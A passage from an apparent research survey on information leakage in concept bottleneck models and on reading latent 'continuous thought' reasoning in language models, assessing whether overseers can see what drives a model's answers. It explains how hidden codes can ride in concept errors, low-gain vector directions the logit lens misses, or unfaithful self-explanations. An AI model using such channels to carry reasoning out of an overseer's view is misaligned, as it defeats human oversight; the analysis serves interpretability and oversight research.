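Rounding also hides the encoder's uncertainty, which can help predict the answer. Lockhart and colleagues showed this with a toy dataset in which the true concept value did not help predict the answer, but the concept was impossible to judge in every example with one of the two answers. A model could do well only by using its uncertainty about the concept. With ordinary rounding, accuracy was 51.9 percent.

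Their repair uses *dropout*, which switches off random neurons and normally runs only during training. They left it on at prediction time, ran the encoder repeatedly on the same input, rounded each output to yes or no, and averaged the results. Accuracy on the toy dataset rose to 95.2 percent. Accuracy on their parity task with both named digits removed stayed at 50.2 percent, so the old leak didn't return. When they averaged the probabilities without rounding, parity accuracy went back up to 64.9 percent.

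Rounding before averaging matters because it removes differences between confident predictions. If one image gets values around 0.02 and another around 0.20, both round to "no" on nearly every run, so the predictor receives about zero for both. Averaging the raw values would preserve the difference.

However, a share of votes is still a number between 0 and 1, and near the decision boundary it varies with distance from the boundary. In the toy dataset, the true concept leaves about one bit of uncertainty about the answer, and a predictor that is right 95.2 percent of the time has removed at least 0.7 bits of it, which is a large leak by the formula for leakage. Lockhart and colleagues count it as a legitimate use of uncertainty, which seems fair if the overseer sees the share of votes and knows what it means. If the overseer sees only "yes", the model is using information that the overseer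 doesn't have.

### How much a hard layer can still carry

A hard layer can carry extra information in its mistakes. Let Eᵢ record whether the layer's value for concept i differs from the true value. Anyone who knows the true values C can work out the layer's values Ĉ from the errors E, and the other way round. The layer's extra information about the answer Y is therefore exactly what its errors reveal:

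I(Y; Ĉ | C) = I(Y; E | C) ≤ H(E) ≤ Σᵢ h(εᵢ).

Here εᵢ is the error rate for concept i, and h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the *binary entropy*, the uncertainty in bits about an event with probability ε. The first inequality holds because the errors cannot carry more information than their entropy. The second holds because, for given error rates, the total entropy of the errors is largest when they are independent.

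At a 5 percent error rate, h(ε) is 0.286 bits, so 112 concepts allow up to about 32 bits. Naming one of 200 equally common species takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. At the 3 percent error rate of the original bird models, the limit is still about 22 bits. It drops below 7.6 bits only when the error rate is under about 0.8 percent, and reaches zero only when there are no errors.

This is only an upper bound. Real errors cluster, since one blurred photograph can spoil many concepts at once, and many errors are unrelated to the species. Leakage also can't exceed H(Y|C), the uncertainty about the species that remains once the true concepts are known. With all 112 species-level labels, H(Y|C) is zero because the true concepts already identify the species. The first bound matters more when the concept list is incomplete. A list of 22 concepts with a 5 percent error rate could still carry up to 6.3 extra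 bits.

Such a code could be very hard to spot. Suppose two species match on every listed concept, and the encoder wrongly outputs "no" for "black wings" on every photograph of one of them. The predictor can now tell them apart. If all 200 species are equally common, this raises the error rate for "black wings" by only half a percentage point, and the average error rate across all 112 concepts by about 0.004 points. Each wrong "no" looks like an ordinary mistake to an overseer, but correcting it can change the predicted species.

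Training is unlikely to produce this code when the encoder learns only from concept labels. The encoder may still make mistakes typical of one species, but a predictor trained on true labels hasn't learned to use them. The risk is much greater when gradients from the task loss can reach the encoder. Rounding normally prevents this because a tiny change in a probability almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. Designers can avoid this with *straight-through gradients*, which round the values when computing the answer but ignore the rounding when computing updates. Training can then push concept values across the threshold wherever that improves the answer.

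The published evidence that hard concepts leak is mixed. Makonnen and colleagues state that hard concepts leak, though less than soft ones. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) agree in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*. Both cite the random-concept experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, in which meaningless yes-or-no labels helped predict whether a digit was odd or even. But that predictor used the concepts' correct labels, so nothing leaked by the conditional formula. The experiment still shows that a hard model can be accurate for reasons that make no sense to a person.

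The bird audit by Saralajew and colleagues is better evidence because its concept scores, even after rounding, identified the species far better than annotators' labels for individual photographs did. But the encoder in that audit was trained without a task loss, and neither the audit nor the random-concept experiment used straight-through gradients, so they don't show how close a hard layer would come to the ceiling under task pressure.

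### Penalizing the extra information

Almudévar and colleagues keep the values soft but make extra information costly. In their design, the encoder sets a probability distribution for each entry zⱼ, and the model draws the entry's value from it. In simplified notation, training minimizes

L = L_Y + βL_C + γ Σⱼ KL(p(zⱼ|x) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ)).

The first two terms are the usual task and concept losses. In the third, p is the distribution the encoder produces from the image, and q is a distribution that depends only on the true value of concept j. The *KL divergence* measures how far p is from q and is zero only when they are the same. The weights β and γ set how much each term counts.

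The penalty is zero only if the encoder produces the same distribution for every image with the same concept value. If p and q are bell curves with the same width σ, the penalty is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Crows and ravens both have black wings, so the penalty pulls their values for that concept towards the same centre. The random draw then makes any small remaining difference hard to use.

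This is a form of *information bottleneck*, a method that keeps only the information in a layer that is relevant to a chosen target. The average penalty for each entry is at least I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information the entry holds about the image beyond its concept. Lowering the penalty therefore limits all extra information, including information about other concepts.

The penalty is still weighed against the task loss, so training will keep a small difference between crows and ravens if it improves accuracy enough. A larger γ raises the improvement required. As with rounding, an incomplete concept list is a problem because removing the extra information removes what the task needs. The penalty also relies on the training labels, so if "curved beak" really means "belongs to a species with a curved beak", the penalty will preserve that meaning.

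Sun and colleagues take away the predictor's ability to learn a code. They use GPT-4 to list visible features for each class, such as a "fan tail" for a goldfish, and record in a fixed table which concepts belong to which class. The score for a class is the sum of the values of its concepts:

ℓⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢ Iᵢⱼ,

where Iᵢⱼ is 1 if concept i belongs to class j and 0 otherwise. Two classes with the same concepts always get the same score, whatever the decimals. Sun and colleagues report less leakage and better accuracy than earlier designs.

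Although the fixed table can't learn to read a code, the encoder can still learn to produce values that the table maps to the correct class. Training backpropagates the classification loss into the encoder and labels each image only with concepts that belong to its correct class. An encoder could therefore learn to recognize a goldfish by its colour and then raise the value for "fan tail", even when the tail is out of view.

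### Side channels

When important concepts are missing, Havasi and colleagues add a *side channel*, a set of unlabelled yes-or-no entries that the predictor can use alongside the named concepts. They used 20 entries for the hospital task and 100 for the bird task. These entries are trained on the task loss with a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model samples values for them and becomes more likely to repeat samples that lead to better answers.

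Mahinpei and colleagues had also tried unlabelled entries, but information still leaked into the named ones during joint training. Havasi and colleagues instead give the predictor the true values of the named concepts during training. Changing the encoder's output for "black wings" therefore can't help the predictor, and the missing information is useful only in the unlabelled entries.

With only some of the concepts available, the side-channel model was about as accurate as a soft joint model. Correcting the named concepts still worked, though somewhat less well on the bird data when training had included only one or two groups of concepts. On the hospital data, the results matched those of a hard model with the full list of concepts.

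The side channel also has an off switch. A small network estimates its likely values from the named concepts alone, and the predictor can use those estimates instead of values computed from the image. Comparing the two modes gives an estimate of how complete the list is:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X).

The score is the share of the available information about the answer that the named concepts contain. A score of 1 means that the image adds nothing once the concepts are known. On the bird dataset, the score reached 1 before the predictor's accuracy with true concepts had peaked. Some attributes, such as belly colour, aren't visible in every photograph, so they help when a person supplies information that the image lacks.

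A hundred yes-or-no entries can hold up to 100 bits, far more than the 7.6 needed to name the species, so the side channel could in principle carry the whole answer. The "black wings" entry goes back to meaning black wings, but the overseer may not know what else affected the prediction. Havasi and colleagues acknowledge that the unlabelled entries may be impossible to interpret. They recommend using these entries where a partial explanation is enough, and switching them off where a person must know every concept behind a prediction.

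### Finding leaks with decision trees

Ragkousis and Parbhoo's method shows where a model leaks information and limits the leakage to those places. Its label predictor is a decision tree, which sorts examples through a series of tests.

First, they train a tree on the true yes-or-no concepts, with a minimum number of examples in each final group, or leaf. This tree contains no leakage. Next, for the examples in each leaf, they replace the concepts used to reach it with the encoder's probabilities and train another small tree with the same minimum leaf size. These examples already share the same yes-or-no answers for the replaced concepts, so a new split on one of those concepts must come from the decimals in the probabilities. Finally, they attach the small trees to the original one.

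The reduction in uncertainty at each new split gives an estimate of leakage. If a split divides a group s into s₁ and s₂, it is

H(Y in s) − [(|s₁|/|s|) H(Y in s₁) + (|s₂|/|s|) H(Y in s₂)],

where |s| is the number of examples in s.

They tried this on the digits 6, 8 and 9, described by length, thickness and width. The first tree had 15 leaves. With a sequentially trained encoder, probabilities allowed further splits in three of them. The leaf with the largest leak gained 0.230 bits, which raised its accuracy from 44.9 to 57.7 percent. With a jointly trained encoder, six leaves split further. The leak in that same leaf was 0.968 bits, and its accuracy rose to 80.7 percent.

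In one example of such a split, the available concepts couldn't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, so the small tree used the probability of "solid breast pattern", with a threshold of 70 percent. An overseer can inspect that rule and decide whether to trust it or go back to the original tree for that group.

On the 45-concept bird task, the original tree was 46.5 percent accurate. Adding the small trees raised this only to 47.4 percent with the sequential encoder, compared with 55.6 percent for a tree that could use probabilities everywhere. With a joint encoder, the combined tree reached 56.6 percent. Total leakage fell with more concept groups. Some of the gain estimated for individual splits may be luck, because a tree picks the best split it can find in its training data. The method is still a useful compromise for a small model, since it identifies the predictions for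 which the readable reasons weren't enough. On very large datasets, the full tree becomes hard to read.

### The argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. He argues that experts can't foresee every concept a task will need, and that labelling a long list of concepts for every image is expensive. Models can use automatically generated concepts instead, but they still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks, which suggests that those lists are incomplete too. A model that predicts from only the true concepts therefore loses I(Y; X | C), the useful information in the image that the list misses.

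He therefore cares more about where the extra information goes. He divides each concept's representation into a part that a person overwrites when correcting it, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ. Leakage is *benign* if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders together contain the useful information that the concept list misses.
- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means all concepts except i. What concept i itself contributes to the answer is in the part that a correction changes.

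To encourage this, he adds a term to the joint training objective:

L = L_Y + λL_C + λ_int L_int, where L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)].

For each training image, L_int measures the error in the model's answer after every concept value is replaced with the true one and the remainder is left unchanged. This trains the model to answer with corrected concepts. In one design, it added only 10 percent to the training time.

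The mathematics behind sufficiency is short. After the corrections, the predictor has the true concepts C and the remainder R. The lowest loss it can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The data fix H(Y|C), so the only way to lower this limit is to put more useful information in R. The proof assumes that the predictor is flexible enough and that corrections leave R intact, and it doesn't guarantee localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that networks tend toward simple solutions, and that using a concept where the correction puts it is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

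The main experiment kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained model, which should leak very little, identified the species correctly 47.6 percent of the time. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled entries reached 73.3 percent when trained with L_int. Its concepts were almost as accurate, with an average AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.939. Corrections improved the model's answers when it was trained with L_int, but had almost no effect without L_int when the side channel was large.

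He also compared how the two models used the named concepts. For each species, he took the five entries with the largest weights in each predictor. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two independent models trained from different random starts. Without L_int, only 2.0 matched on average.

Another test shows why the location of the leak matters. On an animal dataset reduced to 9 of its 85 concepts, L_int made ordinary joint models more accurate than independent ones. But these models had no separate remainder, so the leaked information was in the concept values. Each correction erased some of it and lowered accuracy.

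### Whether a benign leak is safe for an overseer

These results are good evidence against the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. A model can leak a lot, predict well and still respond sensibly when someone corrects a concept. For a bird-identification app, such a model is probably better than one that is wrong more than half the time.

Critics also object that a reader can't reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model with the same concepts explains no more and is much less accurate. But a reader can see everything the independent model's answer depends on, because all 22 entries are named. The leaky model's answer depends on 522 entries, and a reader knows what only 22 of them mean.

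Comparing the largest weights doesn't resolve this, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The accuracy figures suggest that the unlabelled entries matter a lot. The leaky model was more accurate with only some of its concepts corrected than the independent model was with all 22 correct, so it must have used information that those concepts don't contain.

A correction test can't reveal what that information is, because it shows only whether the answer responds to a named concept, not whether something unnamed also affects it. In the cancer-treatment example, where the list includes tumour grade but not spread, the remainder might encode signs of spread, which a doctor would want the model to use. It might also encode which hospital's scanner took the image, because that hospital happened to treat sicker patients. Both help predict the answer in the training data,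 so L_int rewards both, and both can count as benign under the definition. Corrections to the grade could work perfectly in either case.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts like this are a legitimate concern, and that leakage can make corrections much less effective when conditions change. He sets shortcuts aside because all neural networks can learn them, which is true, but exposing them is one of the main reasons to want a readable bottleneck. L_int also creates optimization pressure against this, because it rewards the model for putting everything useful that the list misses into entries nobody can read.

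So "benign" here means that the model is accurate and that corrections work, not that it is safe for an overseer who needs the full reasons. That overseer would do better with an independently trained hard layer, despite its lower accuracy, or with a side channel they can switch off. Running the model with the channel on and off would at least identify the cases where unnamed information changed the answer. In the 22-concept bird experiment, if switching off the unlabelled entries reduced accuracy to the independent model's level, the answer would change for at least a quarter of the photographs.

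## Continuous thoughts read through the vocabulary

A language model that reasons in vectors doesn't have a list of labels chosen by people, as concept models do, so researchers usually use the model's own vocabulary to see which words each vector would have produced if the model had been writing. These words often give an intermediate result of a calculation, which makes the vectors look like an abbreviated chain of thought. But the model passes on the whole vector, and the usual training doesn't require a few words to account for everything in it.

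### How Coconut and CODI train their thoughts

Coconut feeds a model's final internal vector straight back as its next input instead of choosing a token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, call the vector that goes back in a *continuous thought*. If h_t is the final vector at position t, E is the embedding table and e_{t+1} is the next input, then

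ordinary reasoning: e_{t+1} = E(token drawn from softmax(W_U h_t))

Coconut: e_{t+1} = h_t.

A marker after the question switches the model into this mode. After a fixed number of thoughts, a second marker switches it back, and it writes its answer as text.

Training gradually replaces the steps of a written solution with continuous thoughts. Suppose a solution reads "10 ÷ 5 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4, 6 × 4 = 24". In the first stage after ordinary training, two thoughts replace "10 ÷ 5 = 2", and the model predicts the rest of the text. Later stages replace more steps, until six thoughts replace the whole solution. The loss covers only the remaining text, so the thoughts have no target of their own. A thought that encodes "2" would help, but so would any other vector that lets the model predict what comes next. Hao and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't encourage a thought to compress the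 step it replaced.

With GPT-2, Coconut solved 34.1 percent of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 16.5 percent for answering directly and 42.9 percent for written reasoning. Without the stages, Coconut solved 14.4 percent. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus", Coconut scored 97.0 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for written reasoning.

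CODI also feeds vectors back, but Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with a form of self-teaching. One model learns two tasks at the same time. As the teacher, it writes out the solution and the answer. As the student, it sees only the question, produces six thoughts and answers. A third loss pulls the student's internal vectors towards the teacher's at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:". With M layers, the total is

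L = αL_teacher + βL_student + γ(1/M) Σ_l |h_l^teacher − h_l^student|,

where α, β and γ are weights and the last term updates only the student's side. By the time the teacher reaches the colon, it has read the written steps, so its vectors there reflect what those steps contribute to the answer. The student has to arrive at similar vectors by way of its thoughts. GPT-2 trained like this got 43.7 percent on GSM8K, almost the same as the 44.1 percent Shen and colleagues measured for written reasoning. Without the third loss, it got 24.5 percent.

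CODI also passes each thought through a small two-layer network before feeding it back to the model, though this hardly affects accuracy. The overseer reads the vector before it enters this network, while the model uses the output, so the network could amplify something that barely shows up in the overseer's reading.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced both designs on a 4-billion-parameter model, but much of the work on reading continuous thoughts uses GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

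### The logit lens

The usual way to read a continuous thought is the *logit lens*, which multiplies the thought by the unembedding, as if the model were about to write a word, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Hao and colleagues used it on a word problem and found that the first thought decoded to intermediate values in the calculation.

Shen and colleagues did the same with CODI. In one problem whose answer was 9, the thoughts decoded to 20, 7 and 27, all correct intermediate results, with apparently meaningless tokens in between. Among all the problems CODI answered correctly, the top five tokens included the intermediate result 97.1 percent of the time when there was only one. The match rate was 83.9 percent for problems with two intermediate results and 75.0 percent for problems with three.

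These are high rates for a method that needs no training. But a match shows only that the expected number is near the top of the list, and the vector may also encode other information. Shen and colleagues tested whether the decoded tokens could replace the thoughts by training GPT-2 to write out sequences like "20, 7, 27" before answering. It scored 34.0 percent, or 35.7 percent when the sequences included operators such as "×". CODI's 43.7 percent suggests that it learned more than the decoded tokens convey. However, CODI also learned from full written solutions and the text-only models didn't, so the gap doesn't measure hidden content.

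### Directions that the word scores barely register

The unembedding has one row for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the thought. A change in the thought is completely invisible in the softmax probabilities only if it adds the same amount, possibly zero, to every score. GPT-2 has 65 times as many tokens as dimensions, so there is usually no such change.

In practice, an off-vocabulary direction is one with very low *gain*. The gain of a unit-length direction d is ‖W_U d‖, the length of the vector of score changes that d produces. Singular value decomposition of W_U ranks directions by gain.

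Suppose a model has two-number vectors and three tokens: "four" with the row (1, 0.001), "five" with (0.5, −0.001) and "six" with (−1, 0.0005). Changing the first number in a thought affects the token scores a thousand times more than changing the second by the same amount. Suppose also that a neuron in the next layer depends only on the second number.

| | Thought A = (2, −2.5) | Thought B = (2, 2.5) |
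|---|---|---|
| Score for "four" | 1.9975 | 2.0025 |
| Score for "five" | 1.0025 | 0.9975 |
| Score for "six" | −2.00125 | −1.99875 |
| What the neuron in the next layer reads | −2.5 | 2.5 |

Between A and B, the second number changes by 5, which is more than the length of either thought, but no score changes by more than 0.005. The probability of "four" goes from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. An overseer sees "four" both times, while the neuron gets opposite inputs. Rescaling the vectors to a standard length, as language models do, wouldn't help, because A and B are equally long.

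The scores still contain the information if they are read to enough decimal places. In this example, adding the scores for "four" and "six" gives 0.0015 times the second number. This resembles the leak in concept models, where 0.93 and 0.98 both meant "black wings".

Coconut and CODI have no loss term that discourages the use of low-gain directions, so training can increase their use if they help the model predict the answer. An overseer can compute which directions have low gain and check whether the thoughts vary along them, but that wouldn't reveal what the variation means.

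### How much computation points away from the answer

Evidence from ordinary language models suggests that much useful computation happens away from the direction of the final answer. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine models from different random starts, all of the same type as the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and about 125 million parameters. The main measurements come from the five that trained successfully.

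Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Each block adds a vector, called a *write*, to the running internal vector. Oskin normalized each write, multiplied it by the unembedding and measured the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final scores. If u is the normalized write and z is the list of final scores, the angle θ satisfies

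cos θ = (W_U u · z) / (‖W_U u‖ ‖z‖).

A write at 0° pushes straight towards the final prediction. Attention writes were between 75° and 96° in every layer. Feed-forward writes stayed near 85° for most of the network and fell to about 55° at the end. The token that the model eventually predicted settled at the top of the logit lens at layer 9.2 on average, and at 39 percent of positions it settled there only in the last layer.

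An angle near 90° doesn't show that a write lies in a space the unembedding discards, as Oskin describes it, because the angle compares the pattern of scores and ignores their size. If the final scores favour only "London", a write that raises "Paris" by 3 and changes nothing else is at exactly 90°, yet a logit lens on that write would list "Paris" first. Oskin's own breakdown of the writes fits this reading, since the parts at right angles to the answer promote other tokens and mostly cancel out by the end. The measurements therefore show that most writes don't push directly towards the answer, but finding out how much of that activity the unembedding discards would require measuring the gain of each write.

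A separate experiment shows that the arrangement helps the model. Oskin rotated the vectors that attention carries between positions by 10° towards the output direction. This damaged next-token prediction 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size, and 84 times as much at 20°. When each position kept its own rotated vector instead of mixing it with others, the two kinds of rotation did about equal damage. Oskin's explanation is that attention averages information from many positions, and averaging vectors that already point towards particular words would blur the prediction.

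Training the layers to be more readable did harm, though with one method the harm barely showed in the models' scores. When Oskin penalized each layer for decoding to something other than the final prediction, the angle in the middle of the network fell from 75° to as little as 15°, and accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 27 to 14 percent. A second penalty applied only to the angle. Six models trained successfully with it and scored almost as well as normal ones, but they reached the target through large contributions that mostly cancelled out. Their feed-forward blocks added 9,103 to the answer's score on average, and their attention blocks subtracted 8,113. In normal models the feed-forward total was 255. An overseer using the logit lens would have seen the final answer in every layer but learned very little about how the model reached it.

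None of these models reasons in latent vectors, so they are only indirect evidence about Coconut. A continuous thought is Coconut's top-layer vector in latent mode. Unlike an ordinary model's top-layer vector, it doesn't have to produce a word, so there is less reason to expect it to line up with one.

### What word directions reveal

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how much of an internal vector a short list of words can describe. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a generalization of the logit lens. For each layer, they estimated a matrix J that gives the average effect of a small change in that layer on the final vector, then read the layer's vector h as softmax(W_U norm(Jh)). The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix. The two methods agree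 closely in the last several layers, so the new lens probably adds little when the thought comes from those layers.

They ran into the same problem of having more tokens than dimensions. The token directions may span the entire space, so a long enough list of words could describe any vector. They therefore counted only what a short list can express, usually one of no more than 25 words with positive weights, and called this part the *J-space*. It never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the model's internal vectors, and it typically accounted for 6 to 7 percent in vectors representing a single concept.

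The J-space is small but had a large effect on what the model could report. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped one concept for another inside the model. Swapping only the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59 percent of the time. Swapping the rest, which holds about 93 percent of the variation, did so 5 percent of the time. Anthropic reports that without its J-space, Claude could still chat normally and recall simple facts but lost more advanced reasoning abilities.

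This is fairly encouraging for anyone hoping to read a model's deliberate reasoning from word directions. The other 90 percent still matters, since the model uses it for most of what it does. The result comes from a model that learned to reason by producing text, and a model trained with Coconut's loss might divide its computation differently between word directions and the rest.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *J-CoT*, turned these word directions into an actual bottleneck. Their model reasons in cycles. At the end of each cycle, it describes the vectors at eight special positions as weighted lists of words, and only the weights go on to the next cycle. The extraction step looks for weights a ≥ 0 that minimize

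½‖h − Da‖² + λ₁‖a‖₁ + (λ₂/2)‖a‖²,

where the columns of D are the word directions in that layer. The λ₁ term penalizes long lists, so the model loses whatever a fairly short list can't express. Soft tokens also restrict a model to mixtures of words, but they work with input embeddings.

The restriction didn't reduce accuracy. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, the version with no extra training averaged 47.9 percent over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, compared with 45.0 percent for Coconut, 46.5 for CODI and 45.8 for written reasoning. The average rose to 50.2 percent when the special positions were trained along with a gate that controls how strongly the model reads the weights. In another comparison, limiting each position to six words lowered the score by only 0.9 points. At that setting, an overseer would read 48 weighted words per cycle, which seems manageable.

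However, Wu and colleagues didn't test whether people can follow the reasoning from these words, and they say the labels need not be complete concepts. The weights are also continuous, so their exact values could carry a code. Training could encourage such a code because gradients flow through the extraction step, but the main network stays frozen and has less opportunity to learn it.

### Whether decodable patterns cause answers

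Even if the decoded words make sense, the model may not be using them. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested two well-known claims about continuous thoughts by checking whether the patterns cited as evidence also appear in models that lack the supposed mechanism.

One claim is that Coconut solves logic puzzles by exploring several paths at once. Hao and colleagues made the model start writing after each thought and recorded the probability of each possible next step. In one puzzle, the most likely step after the first thought was "lempus", at 0.33. After the second, it was "rorpus", on a different branch, at 0.87. They interpreted this as a breadth-first search, which keeps several options open and narrows them down later. The other claim is that CODI uses its thoughts as a scratchpad for intermediate results.

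The most informative control, *pause-as-thought*, goes through the same training stages as Coconut but replaces the thoughts with fixed learned tokens, so no vector is fed back into the model. It showed the same search pattern as Coconut on the logic puzzles. On arithmetic, its decoded tokens matched correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did.

This refutes the idea that the patterns come specifically from feeding vectors back. The decoded values may still be useful, because a pause-as-thought model could also calculate intermediate results and use them. Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts at test time to find out what the models rely on. The table gives accuracy for GPT-2. "Mixed-stage Coconut" is a variant that kept returning to other training stages at random.

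| Model | Logic puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

On the logic puzzles, Coconut did just as well without its thoughts, so it can't have needed the apparent search to solve them. The original results already suggested this, since Hao and colleagues' pause-token version scored 96.6 percent on these puzzles and a version with no thoughts at all scored 95.5 percent.

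On arithmetic, by contrast, Coconut lost 28 points without its thoughts and CODI lost 16, so both models depended on them. Pause-as-thought had more readable thoughts but lost only 5 points, so how much an overseer could decode was a poor guide to how much the model depended on its thoughts. The mixed-stage model improved without its thoughts, probably because it had kept training on full written solutions and could go back to writing them out.

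Removing thoughts is a crude test, since a model may perform badly just because its input looks unfamiliar, or may reach the answer another way. Aswal and colleagues therefore also looked for the directions within the thoughts that most affect the loss. Deleting those directions reduced arithmetic accuracy in all four models, while deleting the same number of random directions had no effect. The useful content seems to be concentrated in a small part of each vector. The researchers didn't determine what that content means, but they suggest testing whether a short list of words could describe it. The result would help an overseer by showing how much of the useful content the vocabulary can capture. The models had at most 1 billion parameters and used at most six thoughts, so larger ones may behave differently.

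Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They studied models with up to 8 billion parameters and concluded that continuous thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of written reasoning steps. They trained a linear map from each thought to the model's internal vector at the end of the matching written step. The map's outputs were closer to these target vectors than the raw thoughts were, by 0.61 in cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction). The logit lens did less well, with its top token matching the written step 38% of the time.

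Small edits to the thoughts, guided by the correct answer, flipped between 21 and 24 percent of answers. Edits based on the patterns found in the thoughts improved accuracy without further training, which is good evidence that the thoughts contain structure people can use.

"Faithful" is a stronger claim, and some of Chang and colleagues' results count against it. Removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7 percent of the answers. Replacing them with all the thoughts from another problem changed 2.5 percent, compared with 95 percent for transplanting a written solution. Chang and colleagues stress that the transplanted thoughts shifted the model towards the other problem's answer more often than the written solutions did. Even so, if the thoughts are a plan, the model rarely follows it. The guided edits show that pushing a thought in the right direction can change the answer, but not that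 the thought's normal contents determine the answer. The linear map also needed a control, such as a map that always predicts the average written step, to show how much of its accuracy came from the individual thought.

The two papers are compatible if continuous thoughts contain usable information but the easily decoded part doesn't reliably show what the model is doing. Aswal and colleagues' tests are more relevant to oversight because they compared readable patterns with controls and checked what happened when the thoughts were removed.

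### Training a model to explain its own thoughts

Another approach is to make the thoughts explainable during training. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, trained a model called SELR to reason in vectors, as Coconut does, and also to translate those vectors into written reasoning. If Z is the set of thoughts, the loss is

L = −(1/|answer|) log p(answer | question, Z) − (1/|steps|) log p(written steps | Z),

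where |answer| and |steps| are lengths in tokens. The first term rewards correct answers. The second rewards the same model for reproducing a reference solution from its thoughts alone, without seeing the question. In some versions, the model translates one thought at a time into one step.

The second term improved accuracy slightly. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained in a single stage solved 35.0 percent of GSM8K with it and 34.0 percent without it. Training in two stages raised this to 42.5 percent, compared with 30.8 percent for Coconut on the same model. Written reasoning reached 64.1 percent but used many more tokens. In a model that answers questions about images, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 63.7 percent with the explanation loss, 61.5 percent without it and 62.9 percent for the original model.

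GPT-4o rated SELR's translations as closer to the reference solutions than those of Heima, an earlier system that uses separate models as translators. But nothing in SELR's loss forces a translation to be complete. The second term requires the thoughts to contain enough information to reproduce the reference solution, but doesn't limit what else they contain. Suppose a thought encodes "6 × 4 = 24" and, in another direction, a guess based on the style of the question. The translator can ignore the guess and still get a perfect score, while the part of the model that writes the answer uses it. The loss doesn't penalize this leakage, which is I(Y; Z | T), where Y is the answer, Z is the thoughts and T is the translated text.

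Zhao and colleagues describe the thoughts as an information bottleneck because the translator receives no other input. That is true of the translation, but the model also has access to the question and any image when it writes its answer. It could therefore produce thoughts that translate into a good explanation but reach its answer some other way.

Zhao and colleagues tested faithfulness by having GPT-4o score, from 0 to 1, how well each translation agreed with the model's final answer. For the image model with the highest overall score, the average was 0.53 when the answer was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. They see this gap as a sign that the translations reflect real reasoning. Another explanation is that the translator learned from correct solutions and tends to produce something like one even when the model is about to give a wrong answer. Either way, the translations matched the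 model's answers less well when it was wrong, which is when an overseer would most need them.

A stricter test would change the thoughts without changing the translation and see whether the answer changes. Training could also penalize information that the translation omits, for example by requiring that the original vector can be reconstructed from the text, as natural language autoencoders do.

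## Reasoning with weighted mixtures of words

Coconut's continuous thoughts can point in any direction, including directions that barely change the word scores. *Soft tokens* have less freedom, because each one is a weighted average of the embeddings of real words. An overseer can read a soft token as a short list of words with percentages, which looks much easier to follow than a vector. But the model's next pass receives an average computed from the exact percentages, so training could lead the model to encode information in small differences in the percentages.

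### How Soft Thinking works

Normally, a language model gives every token i a probability pᵢ, draws one token and looks up its embedding Eᵢ. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, proposed skipping the draw and feeding back the average of the embeddings, weighted by probability:

e = Σᵢ pᵢEᵢ.

If "four" has a probability of 0.7 and "five" has 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the embedding of "four" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "five". Zhang and colleagues kept only the most probable tokens and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. Keeping 10 or 15 tokens worked best. When the most probable token is the marker that ends the reasoning, the model switches to writing its answer as ordinary text.

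The method needs no training. Zhang and colleagues justify it with an approximation. If x is the question and y is an answer, then

p(y | x) = Σᵢ pᵢ p(y | x, Eᵢ) ≈ p(y | x, Σᵢ pᵢEᵢ).

The sum in the middle averages the model's answers after each possible next word. The expression on the right runs the model once on the averaged word. The two are equal only if the model's output changes in proportion to its input. This isn't true of real models, but the approximation is reasonable when one word has most of the weight.

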